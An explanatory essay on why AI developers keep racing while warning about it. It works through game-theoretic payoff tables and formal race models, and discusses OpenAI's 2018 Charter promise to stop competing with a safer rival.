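# Why AI developers warn about a race and keep racing

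## What a race between AI developers is, and four explanations for staying in it

An AI race is a competition in which companies or countries each try to build the most capable AI before their rivals do. The companies include OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude), Google and Meta. Their leaders and employees have said for years that competition pushes the companies to build powerful systems faster than is safe. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), by three researchers at OpenAI, argued that competitive pressure could lead AI companies to spend too little on safety. The companies have still kept building and releasing powerful systems.

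On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the product of its largest training run to date, which used more than 100,000 specialised processors at a site in Texas. Greg Brockman, the company's president, told reporters he personally believed OpenAI had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the company defines as AI that can outperform humans at most economically valuable work, according to Axios's *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Three days later its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), warned in *An Alien Mind* that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Alignment means getting an AI system to try to do the right thing by human standards, and scaling means training systems on ever more computing power. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reposted the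 essay and called it important, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*.

### The vocabulary of the race

A frontier developer, or lab, is a company that builds some of the most capable AI models of the day. California's SB 53, a 2025 law, defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

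Race dynamics are the pressure on each developer to move faster, or to spend less on safety, because rivals might get ahead. Askell and colleagues described how the pressure spreads. One company cuts its testing to gain speed, which improves its own expected place in the race and worsens everyone else's. The others then have a reason to cut their testing too. Such a race needs no endpoint, since companies may compete indefinitely to stay ahead of one another.

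*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) uses a stricter definition, under which an actor races only if its main aim in AI development is to reach AGI before others do. By that standard, the paper argued that no race was under way in 2025, because governments were investing little in frontier systems, staff still moved between leading labs and countries, and developers let anyone download many of the best models. Race dynamics in the looser sense affect a company even if it mostly wants customers.

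Competitive acceleration occurs when developers respond to one another in this way and the whole field speeds up. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) noted that Anthropic, Meta and Google all announced updates to their leading models in the week of Astra's release, and that OpenAI presented Astra as better than Anthropic's most advanced models. Such clusters of announcements are consistent with competitive acceleration but are weak evidence of it, because companies prepare large models long before they announce them. A shared date may reflect competition for attention more than a change in anyone's pace of research.

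Unilateral restraint means slowing down or holding back a model whatever rivals do. Pachocki promised some of it when he wrote that OpenAI would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed". A conditional commitment is a promise to slow down only if rivals do too, or only while one holds a lead. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed conditional limits in the same month. *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous* (Umoh, 2026) reports that these limits depended on coordination across the industry, not on Anthropic acting alone.

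### Two payoff tables

Whether a developer that fears the race should slow down depends on what it expects its rival to do and what it would gain by racing alone. Game theorists show such choices in payoff tables. Each cell lists the developer's payoff first and its rival's second, and higher numbers are better.

The best-known case is the prisoner's dilemma, which goes back to an experiment that Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation ran on two colleagues in 1950.

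| Prisoner's dilemma | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer slows** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Developer races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the rival slows, the developer gets 5 by racing and 3 by slowing. If the rival races, the developer gets 1 by racing and 0 by slowing. The developer therefore does better by racing, whatever the rival does. The same is true for the rival, so both race and each gets 1, although each would have gotten 3 if both had slowed.

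Trusting the rival to slow does not make slowing the better choice. If the developer thinks the rival will slow with probability *p*, slowing is worth 3*p* on average, and racing is worth 5*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 4*p*. Racing is therefore worth 1 + *p* more, and this margin grows as the developer becomes more confident that the rival will slow.

A small change in the payoffs produces a milder problem, the assurance game, which is also known as the stag hunt.

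| Assurance game | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer slows** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Developer races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

If the rival slows, the developer now does better by slowing too, scoring 4 rather than 3. If the rival races, it still does better by racing, scoring 2 rather than 0. Both developers slowing and both racing are therefore equilibria, meaning that neither developer can gain by changing course alone. The better choice depends on *p*, the probability that the rival slows. Slowing has an expected value of 4*p*, and racing has an expected value of 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2, so slowing is better when *p* is greater than two thirds.

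Two developers who both want a slower pace can thus keep racing only because each doubts that the other will slow down. If each thinks the other is equally likely to slow or race, slowing is worth 2 and racing 2.5. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) calls this kind of equilibrium "risk-dominant", meaning that it is the better choice for a player who has no idea what the other will do. The threshold depends on the payoffs. If a race between both were worth only 1 to each, say because both had come to see it as more dangerous, slowing would become the better choice at any *p* above one half. Shared fear of the race therefore lowers how much each developer must trust the other for slowing to be the better choice.

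Researchers disagree about which table fits AI development, largely because they disagree about the value of a lone lead. Askell and colleagues listed the usual advantages of leading: a leader can keep its methods secret, make it hard for customers to switch, and secure scarce hardware and talent early. They also conceded that latecomers sometimes do better, because they can learn from the leader's research and mistakes. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, writing mainly about states, argued that a lead in AI may not bring lasting dominance, since rivals can steal or copy a model. So they lowered the payoff of racing alone to equal that of mutual restraint, and concluded that racing was no longer the dominant strategy.

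That change does not quite turn the situation into an assurance game. With their revised numbers, a developer still does better by racing if its rival races, and no worse if its rival holds back. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a weak prisoner's dilemma. Trust matters only if a developer prefers shared restraint to a lead of its own. Fear of losing control of its own system could give it that preference. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) formally models two firms that share a risk of disaster, and finds that racing and a slower pace can both be stable when the risk is moderate.

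### Four explanations and what each predicts

The simplest reading of the developers' behaviour is that they mean what they say but cannot act on it alone. On this reading they face a collective action problem, in which all would be better off if all held back, but each has reason not to hold back by itself. AI executives increasingly describe their position this way and ask governments, rivals and outside bodies to impose restraint on everyone, as Curi, Mills and Fried (2026) reported in *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*. If they are right, developers will slow down when their rivals verifiably do. This follows in the assurance game, because proof of the rival's restraint raises *p* above the threshold. It does not follow in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, because a developer whose rival has stopped gets 5 by racing on. Developers in that position would also need penalties,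 or dealings that continue long enough that a betrayal now would lose them cooperation later. Askell and colleagues pointed out that repetition can make a prisoner's dilemma resemble a stag hunt. If penalties or continued dealings of this kind were in place and a developer still kept up full speed after confirming that its rivals had slowed, that would be strong evidence against this explanation.

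Critics suspect that the warnings are for show. A company that calls its own product dangerously powerful is also telling investors that the product is powerful, and telling lawmakers that its makers are the responsible people to consult. Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, wrote in September 2026 that technology companies have a long history of saying one thing while paying lobbyists to do the opposite, a remark that Curi and colleagues quoted. Economists call a statement that costs the speaker nothing cheap talk. They contrast it with a costly signal, which is an act too expensive for an insincere person to imitate. If the signaling explanation is right, warnings should cluster around fundraising and lawmaking, and they should cost the company nothing. Cost is a better test than timing, because a company truly alarmed by its newest model will probably speak up around the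 time of release, when it is also courting customers and investors. Giving up months of revenue is better evidence of sincerity because it is harder to fake.

Commitment failure means making a promise in good faith and dropping it when keeping it requires a large sacrifice. Economists call the cause time inconsistency, meaning that the course that looked best in advance no longer looks best when the time comes to act. The sign of commitment failure is that a company weakens a promise as the time to keep it approaches, for instance by adding an exception to a safety rule shortly before the rule would bind. An outright breach is more ambiguous, because it fits cheap talk equally well. OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a team working on the alignment of very capable AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a press report that the company did not keep the promise,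 and they note that it disbanded the team in 2024. To tell the two explanations apart, one would have to know whether the company kept the promise while doing so required little sacrifice.

Finally, a developer may race because it believes the world is safer with that developer in front. Altman and Amodei have both said that a more democratic world depends on democratic countries building AGI before authoritarian ones. Pachocki said OpenAI saw large-scale training as the only way to be at the frontier and so to influence what AGI does to the world. He thought the strongest argument for building much smarter models quickly was the need for defences against other people's AI. A developer that fully holds this belief will race even if its rivals would stop, because it believes its lead protects the world.

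A weaker form of the belief is easy to confuse with it. A company might think its own system would be worse than no system but build it anyway because it expects a rival's to be even worse. Askell and colleagues raised this possibility in a footnote. Such a company would gladly stop if everyone else did, and its conduct would look the same from outside as that of a company caught in a collective action problem. Pachocki's essay is closer to the weaker form, since he denied that greatly speeding up AI research was the right collective course and called for coordination to slow it where necessary.

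### Why the explanations overlap

These accounts explain partly different things, so more than one can be true. The collective action account concerns the payoffs, while the signaling account concerns how companies use public statements. A company stuck in a real prisoner's dilemma can also use its warnings to impress investors.

Beliefs also help set the payoffs. An executive who is convinced that only his own company can handle AGI safely will put a high value on racing alone. If that value rises from 3 to 5 in the assurance game, racing becomes the better choice whatever the rival does. Commitments can fail because the same value rises over time. A company may sign a promise when racing alone seems worth little, then have to decide whether to keep it when a finished model and waiting customers have made racing alone worth more.

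People within a company can also disagree about what it is doing. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, saying that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed with him about the danger but wrote that he believed the company was trying its best. Curi and colleagues reported both statements. People who disagree this much about their employer may work on the same model for different reasons, so the decision to release it may have no single motive.

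### Why releases are an imperfect measure of racing

Release dates are public and easy to compare, but they are incomplete evidence of who is racing, because a developer trains a model, and often uses it inside the company, before selling it to anyone. California's law distinguishes these stages. A company becomes a frontier developer once it starts a large enough training run, whereas deploying a model means making it available to a third party. The law also requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use, according to AGORA's text.

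OpenAI's own figures suggest how much a developer can do out of public view. By mid-August 2026, before Astra's release, AI agents in its research organisation were running for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour, according to The Next Web. Before June, the agents' total had been smaller than the humans'. The number of experiments per researcher had reached its highest level since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, although people still decided whether to scale, pause or deploy a system, according to a company post covered by Fortune (2026). Five days after the release, OpenAI disclosed that an unreleased model, more powerful than Astra, had proved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics.

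A postponed release is also poor evidence that a company's computing power is sitting idle. On 7 August OpenAI moved Astra into more secure computing environments, after early evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, the number of processors allotted to Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent. Other models took up about 85 percent of that reduction, according to figures reported by The Next Web, so OpenAI's total use of computing power in the workloads analysed barely changed. These figures cover one week at one company, and moving work to other models may still have slowed progress on the most capable one. Nor does a release prove that training is continuing, since a company could halt all new training and still release a model it had already finished.

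Rivals have the same difficulty as outside observers. Fudenberg and Koh found that a slower pace is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities until deployment. The longer a firm that speeds up can hide its progress, the larger the lead it can build before its rival can respond. A developer that sees only that its rival is releasing few models therefore has little reason to raise its estimate of *p*. It would need to know what its rival is training and how the rival uses its models internally.

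## What game theory predicts about safety in a race

In the payoff tables, each developer chooses between slowing and racing. Real developers also choose how much care to take, such as how long to test a model and how much computing power to spend on safety research. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models that choice, and economists writing about AI races in 2026 still cite it.

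### The 2013 model

Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability *c* and picks a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI works. If the AI doesn't work, it causes a disaster.

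A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e*, or enmity, measures how much the team minds a rival's win. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. The follower can still win by taking fewer precautions. If the leader's safety level is *s*, the follower must go just below *s* − Δ to overtake, and its expected payoff is then just under *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets 1 − *e* with probability *s*, which is worth *s*(1 − *e*) on average. Overtaking therefore pays when

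*s* − Δ > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*.

Two teams that start out careful and keep undercutting each other will stop when the leader's safety level has fallen to Δ/*e*, where Δ is the lead and *e* is enmity. If the lead is larger than *e*, the leader can maintain complete safety. This matches the paper's result that the winner's safety equals Δ/*e*, capped at 1.

With enmity at 0.5, a lead of 0.1 gives a safety level of 0.2 and so an 80% risk of disaster. A lead of 0.4 gives a safety level of 0.8 and a 20% risk. The leader with the small lead can't be more careful, because the follower would then gain by overtaking it. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.6, the follower's expected payoff would be 0.3 if it let the leader win and almost 0.5 if it overtook. At 0.2, the follower's expected payoff is 0.1 either way.

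Only the follower's enmity matters in this calculation, because the leader would rather win at Δ/*e* than lose, whatever it thinks of its rival. The point does not come up in the paper, where all teams have the same enmity. A leader could therefore take more precautions and still win if it made losing less painful for the follower. Armstrong and colleagues suggested sharing technologies, merging into joint projects and agreeing on common aims to reduce enmity.

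### More teams and more information

In the full model, each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, μ. A high μ means that skill mostly decides the race and cutting corners adds little. The paper's formulas give these average risks of disaster when enmity and μ are both 0.5:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 50% | 80% |
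| Only its own capability | 78% | 86% |
| Every team's capability | 67% | 83% |

More teams mean more danger in every row. When capabilities are public, this is because the best team's average lead over the next best shrinks from a third of μ with two teams to a sixth with five. The one exception is that extra teams make the race safer when teams know only their own capabilities and skill matters a great deal. At μ = 5, the risk then falls from 3% with two teams to about 1.3% with five, because only weak teams take risks in that situation and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

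Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that ignorance is safest, because a team that doesn't know where it stands can't tell whether it is in a close race. Whether private or public information is safer depends on the parameters, and public information is more dangerous at high enmity and high μ. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, studied states racing for a military technology and found that public information was less risky than private information. States that learn they are far apart compete less, while states that learn they are close cut safety drastically, but the first effect was generally larger.

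These results only weakly support secrecy between AI companies. The teams in the 2013 model choose a safety level once and can't react to one another, so they have no use for information about a rival's conduct. That information becomes valuable when a developer can respond to a rival that slows down.

### Who suffers from a disaster

*To regulate or not* (Han et al., 2019) divides the race into rounds. In each round, a careful team gives up some of its payoff and moves at speed 1, while a careless team gives up nothing and moves faster. A team that is careless in half the rounds is half as likely to cause a disaster as one that is always careless, and the disaster hurts only that team. The model is evolutionary, so strategies with higher payoffs become more common.

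Private risk of this kind can restrain a selfish team. If two careful teams would split a prize equally, then, ignoring the cost of being careful, a team that cut corners to win the whole prize would gain only if its own chance of disaster were below one half. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) uses a similar game, in which a careful choice moves a company forward by 1 step and a careless one by 1.5. The race lasts nine rounds on average, so a company that is always careless advances 13.5 steps on average, while one that is always careful advances 9. A careless choice gains more ground in every round, and the penalty comes only at the end, when a company with many careless rounds may lose everything it has earned.

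A disaster that hits everyone deters a developer less than one that hits only that developer. Suppose a rival will soon launch a system with a 30% chance of catastrophe. If a developer launches an equally dangerous system first, and the rival then has no reason to launch, the chance of catastrophe is still 30% and only the winner changes. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the extreme version of this conclusion, in which players race however large the catastrophe would be.

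Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, found something similar among firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. Above a critical number of firms, each keeps racing even though it expects AGI to do it more harm than good, because a firm that left the race would lose its chance of winning and still suffer from a rival's catastrophe. In UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Bueno de Mesquita says executives may call for regulation because common rules would relieve the pressure to keep up with rivals, and not necessarily out of public spirit.

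Whether a large shared danger deters racing depends on how much one developer's restraint reduces the chance of catastrophe. Restraint does little if rivals would build the same system anyway, but more if the developer is well ahead or its rivals would slow down in response.

### How much speed competition adds

Armstrong and colleagues asked how competition affects precautions, while Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) holds safety spending fixed and examines how competition affects speed. The model covers the period between an AI that automates machine learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides what share of its computing power to use for making its models more capable. Going slower gives safety researchers more time before each new level of capability, but it also means the lab reaches the more advanced AI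 later and is less likely to win a commercial prize.

In the basic case with three labs, a month's delay costs a lab 2.75%, of which 0.25% comes from receiving money later and 2.5% from worse odds of winning the prize. Gan measures danger as cumulative hazard, the monthly rates of catastrophe added up over the whole period. Each lab's models account for a third of the industry's danger, so a lab that waits alone removes only a third of the danger that all three would remove by waiting together. A lab would therefore choose to wait on its own only if a joint delay would cut the total danger by about 8.3 percentage points (3 × 2.75). If a common rule delayed all three labs, none would lose ground to another, and a cut of 0.25 points would be enough to justify the delay.

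| Gan's scenarios | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs, prize unrelated to speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Two labs racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Four or five labs racing | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

These figures illustrate a scenario and are not forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of the contest so that racing labs would spend half their computing power on research. The model is therefore not evidence that competition makes labs spend half. It does show that impatience and shared danger alone would not explain such speed if the risk were this high. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about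 12%, no strength of contest makes labs settle on the assumed 50% share. The common rule is also extreme, since it would nearly halt capability research. A milder rule that allowed at most a year's delay would lower the chance of catastrophe to 47%.

### When safety research makes a race more dangerous

Better safety methods lower the risk of any given system, but they can also lead a developer to build a riskier one. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe call this effect risk compensation in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of states racing to deploy a technology that could harm them all.

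Suppose a developer can release a cautious system with a 10% chance of disaster and a 60% chance of winning the market, or a fast system with a 50% chance of disaster and a 90% chance of winning. If the developer cares only about winning without a disaster, it releases the cautious system, which has a 0.9 × 0.6 = 54% chance of achieving that, compared with 0.5 × 0.9 = 45% for the fast one. If researchers then halve the fast system's risk of disaster to 25%, its chance of winning without a disaster rises to about 68%. The developer switches to it, and the risk to everyone rises from 10% to 25%. If researchers had instead cut the fast system's risk to 5%, the switch would have made everyone safer.

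Gan found a partial version of the same effect. When he made safety research 25% more productive, the chance of catastrophe would have fallen from 75% to 63% if the labs had kept their pace, but they sped up, and it fell only to 66%. It fell further, to about 54%, when he forced every lab to use 25% of its computing power for safety instead of 5%, even though the labs then put all the rest into capability research.

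Safety research can also make restraint easier to sustain. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh compare firms that race with firms that advance only as fast as safety research does. The faster safety research moves, the less growth the careful firms give up. With the profit figures from the paper's examples and a constant hazard of 0.3 whenever capabilities are ahead of safety, racing is the only stable outcome if safety research moves at half the firms' top speed. If it moves at nine tenths of that speed, careful pacing is stable and racing is not.

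These models give different answers because they make different assumptions about what safety research does. In the model of Stafford and colleagues, it makes a reckless choice less dangerous. Fudenberg and Koh assume that it raises the level of capability that is safe to build. A method that catches one failure in an AI system about to ship fits the first assumption better, while a general method for controlling more capable systems fits the second better.

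### What makes restraint hold

Askell and colleagues listed five conditions that make companies more likely to cooperate on safety:

- They trust one another to cooperate.
- They gain a lot if everyone cooperates.
- They lose little if they cooperate and others don't.
- They gain little by exploiting others' cooperation.
- They lose a lot if nobody cooperates.

Each condition changes a probability or a number in the payoff tables, just as a shared fear of racing did in the assurance game.

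Askell and colleagues also pointed out that a company that visibly trusts its rival more gives the rival a reason to trust it in return, and that distrust spreads in the same way. They compared self-regulation among American nuclear power operators with self-regulation in the chemical industry. Observers generally consider the nuclear scheme more successful, perhaps because a government regulator monitors it and can impose penalties.

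Models disagree about what a company can achieve by slowing down alone. UChicago News reports that in the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a firm that convincingly commits to a slower pace causes its competitors to slow down too. In Gan's model, the effect depends on the ratio of the prize to what each lab keeps if it loses. When one lab slows down slightly, its rivals also slow down if this ratio is greater than *N*(*N* − 2), where *N* is the number of labs, and speed up if it is smaller. The threshold is 0 for two labs, so a single rival always slows down. It is 3 for three labs and 8 for four, so with four labs the prize must be more than eight times what each lab keeps if it loses. Gan's basic case has three labs and a ratio of exactly 3, so a little restraint by one lab has no effect on the others. A lot of restraint does slow them, but only part of the way. Gan also found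 that a voluntary pledge to adopt the common pace would not hold, because each lab would gain by speeding up again.

Firms can do better if each sees what the other is doing. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can each stop permanently at any time. If each immediately sees the other stop, neither continues past the point where the danger would outweigh the profit for a firm whose rival has already stopped. A firm that stops there knows its rival will see this and stop too. If each firm takes long enough to learn that the other has stopped, both may race forever, which makes disaster certain.

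However, faster detection also means each firm loses less by waiting for the other to stop first. At moderate levels of trust, faster detection can destroy an equilibrium in which both firms stop early, and only even faster detection restores it.

Racing can have only a slightly higher payoff than restraint. In one example from *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a leader whose rival never slows down gets a payoff of 0.3448 if it keeps racing and 0.3396, about 1.5% less, if it slows down until the rival catches up. If the rival would slow down after catching up, the leader's decision to slow down would lead to a permanently safe pace. Executives who describe themselves as trapped may therefore be right that they have an incentive to race, even when a modest change in what they expect of their rivals would remove it.

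### When a delay proves sincerity

All of this assumes that a developer can convince its rivals that it intends to cooperate, which words alone are unlikely to do. Askell and colleagues noted that companies should be willing to spend resources on credible demonstrations of that intent. The economist Michael Spence explained in 1973 how a costly act can be convincing, using the example of job applicants who get an education to prove their ability.

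Suppose that a developer gains 5 if lawmakers, staff and rivals believe that it takes safety seriously, and that it can delay a model to persuade them. Any developer that delays loses 8 in revenue, but a sincere one values the extra safety work at 5, so its net loss is 3. The sincere developer comes out ahead by 2 if it delays. An insincere one would lose 3, so it doesn't delay. Observers who see a delay can then conclude that the developer is sincere.

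In general, a delay separates the two when

cost to the sincere developer < gain from being believed < cost to the insincere developer.

Whether a delay is informative depends on its length and on the gain from being believed. If costs rise in proportion to time, a delay half as long costs the sincere developer 1.5 and the insincere one 4, so both will delay and observers will learn nothing. A delay twice as long costs them 6 and 16, so neither will do it. With these numbers, a delay is informative only if it lasts between about 0.63 and 1.67 times the original length. If being believed were worth 9, perhaps because a strict law was about to pass, an insincere developer would also accept the original delay.

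A company may lose little by delaying a release if its model is unfinished or its data centres are full, so such a delay isn't evidence that it cares about safety. To judge sincerity from a delay, observers would also need to know how much revenue the company gave up and whether it would have released the model that late anyway.

### Promises that cost more when they fall due

A sincere developer may still break its word. The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed in 1977 why this can happen even to a decision-maker that foresees everything. In one of their examples, a government wants to keep people from building houses on a flood plain. Its best plan is to announce that it will never build a dam there. But if people build anyway, protecting their houses becomes the best policy, and people who foresee this will ignore the announcement.

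A safety promise can have the same flaw. Suppose a developer promises to hold back any model that fails a certain test. The developer gains 5 at once, because safety-minded researchers join the company and lawmakers leave it alone. The developer thinks a model has a one in five chance of failing the test, in which case it would lose 10 by holding the model back. The expected loss is 2, so making the promise and keeping it gains the developer 3 on average.

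When a model then fails, the developer has already received the 5 and will not have to give it back. It would now lose the full 10 by keeping the promise but only 4 in reputation by breaking it, so it breaks the promise, even though none of the numbers has changed since it made it. Outsiders who can do the same sums will not believe the promise in the first place, so the developer will not receive the 5.

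The developer would be better off if it could bind itself to its promise. Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that giving up the freedom to back down can be an advantage. If the developer also had to forfeit 7 to an outside body for breaking the promise, its total loss from doing so would be 11, and it would keep its word. It could also let an outsider decide whether the model is released. But a bound developer can't respond if its rivals race ahead. It can make the promise conditional on what they do, but then it has to be able to observe them, and it gains an excuse for dropping the promise.

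The temptation to break an agreement may also grow while everyone is keeping it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a pause between a leader and a follower. The follower would need 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause, but only 5.74 months after both sides have complied for two years. Inspectors would therefore have less and less time to discover a breach before the violator benefited from it.

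### What happens when each developer trusts only itself

In the 2013 model, a developer that thinks the world is safer with it in front may have high enmity, because it thinks a rival would misuse even an AI that works. With a lead of 0.4, raising the follower's enmity from 0.5 to 1 lowers the leader's safety level from 0.8 to 0.4 and raises the risk of disaster from 20% to 60%. A trailing developer with this conviction therefore makes the leader reduce safety, even if the leader feels no enmity.

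The other possibility is that the developer expects its rival's AI to fail more often. Suppose two developers with no enmity would each choose a safety level of 0.8, but each wrongly thinks the other would choose 0.5. Each is then willing to cut its safety to 0.6 to win, because 0.6 is still better than 0.5. If competition takes them that far, the risk of disaster doubles from 20% to 40%, although both acted to reduce it. Better information about each other's safety practices would have prevented this. But if a developer is right that its rival would be less safe, its decision to race may make the world safer.

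### Testing the assumptions

*A single winner.* Arriving first may help a company without guaranteeing that it leads. In Gan's model, a lab a year ahead of two equal rivals wins the prize 55% of the time, compared with a third of the time if all three are level. Halving the contest's sensitivity to timing lowered the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 49%, and doubling the sensitivity raised it to 81%. Emery-Xu and colleagues also found that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead makes a big difference to who wins. The link between the value of a lead and the danger of the race therefore holds even without a winner-take-all finish. But in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, which models a race with no end, careless racing need not be the only stable outcome.

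*Fixed enmity.* Companies can come to trust each other more or less during the race, so a developer's early conduct may change how dangerous the race is later. Stafford and colleagues found that close races are the most dangerous when the rivals are only moderately hostile or the laggard is weak. If the rivals are very hostile and the laggard is fairly capable, the laggard will gamble on an unsafe system to get ahead, but it becomes more careful as it catches up.

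The 2013 model assumes that safety only slows a team down. However, customers may pay more for a reliable AI system, which Askell and colleagues listed among the ordinary market reasons for taking care. Suppose instead that the first 0.3 of safety didn't slow either team. Neither would then go below 0.3, and a leader with a lead of 0.1 could go up to 0.4 without being overtaken. At an enmity of 0.5, the risk of disaster would drop from 80% to 60%. A leader with a lead of 0.4 could already choose a safety level of 0.8, so its risk would stay at 20%. Safety work that doesn't slow a team down therefore reduces risk most in a close race. Competition would still reduce the precautions that customers don't notice or won't pay for.

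Game-theoretic models of a race can treat each company as a single rational decision-maker. Askell and colleagues treated companies as if they cared only about profit, but thought this implausible because employees and investors care about other things too. They warned that treating companies this way could lead them to behave that way. A company may also neglect safety without deciding to, because nobody foresaw the effects of a small budget. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, people and leading language models played a racing game, and the language models followed more extreme strategies than the people did. A game-theoretic model that gives every developer the same strategy may therefore miss much of the variation among real decision-makers.

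Doubts about a rival's rationality can be enough to keep a race going. Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* considers a case in which two rational firms would each prefer to stop at once if the other did, but each suspects that the other is an irrational type that will never stop. When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster, even if both firms are rational. At intermediate levels of trust, stopping at once and racing to disaster are both possible. When trust is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever.

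## OpenAI's 2018 promise to stop competing

In April 2018, when OpenAI was still purely a nonprofit, it published a short Charter on how it would pursue its mission of making sure that AGI benefits everyone. In it, OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development could become a race that left too little time for safety. It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting" that project. OpenAI would settle the details in case-by-case agreements, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

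The 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues shows how such a promise could make a race safer. With a lead of 0.1 over its rival and enmity at 0.5, the leader's safety level could be no higher than 0.2. If the rival withdraws and no one else is racing, the leader can take every precaution. But if a third developer with the same enmity is also 0.1 behind, the withdrawal alone doesn't raise the leader's safety level, because the leader still has to stay ahead of the third developer. If the developer that withdraws also hands over its staff and computers, and this widens the leader's lead over the third developer to 0.3, the leader's safety level can rise to 0.6. In a race among several companies, the promise to assist therefore matters as much as the promise to stop.

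The clause was still in the Charter on OpenAI's website in June 2026. However, new principles that OpenAI published that April omitted it, and Euronews (2026) took this to mean that the company would no longer step aside. The omission does not repeal the promise, but it makes OpenAI's intentions less clear.

### What the clause leaves open

The Charter doesn't say who decides whether a rival is value-aligned or safety-conscious, so the decision falls to OpenAI, even though it would have to stop competing if it decided that a rival qualified. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* (2025), signed by former OpenAI employees, law professors and AI researchers, urged the attorneys general of California and Delaware to ask whether OpenAI thought other frontier companies were not aligned with its mission.

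It is also unclear whose estimate of a rival's odds counts. OpenAI can't see its rivals' unreleased models, and the rivals have reasons to exaggerate or hide their progress. If two labs had both made the promise and each had a 60% chance of building AGI within two years, a rule based only on the odds would require each to stop and help the other. The Charter avoids this by requiring the rival to be close to AGI "before we do", but in a near tie nobody can tell who is ahead. The 2013 model also predicts the least safety in near ties.

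OpenAI did agree to outside verification of AGI in its dealings with Microsoft, one of its largest investors. Their contract tied some of Microsoft's rights to whether OpenAI had built AGI. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reports that, under terms agreed in October 2025, an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration that it had. This provision was separate from the Charter, and Willison (2026) noted that it appeared to end in April 2026.

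Assisting a rival could mean anything from sharing research to merging. The open letter suggested that OpenAI could offer computing power, staff and intellectual property to another American company or to the US government. Any such deal would need the other side's consent and might break competition law. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in September 2026, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow AI down. A deal in which one leading developer stopped competing with another would be an obvious target for a similar suit.

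A rival would struggle to enforce the promise, because the Charter is a statement of principles, not a contract with the rival. California's attorney general has a better chance. OpenAI agreed in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) that its for-profit company would publish the Charter, which the agreement describes as the principles the company "will use" to carry out its mission. *Not For Private Gain* (2026) reads this as a duty to adopt the Charter, but the San Francisco court that would hear any dispute might find only a duty to publish it. The agreement also requires OpenAI's nonprofit to give the state 21 days' notice before it consents to a change in the company's mission, but it requires no such notice for edits to the Charter, so OpenAI may be able to delete the promise without warning the state.

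### Has a rival met the trigger?

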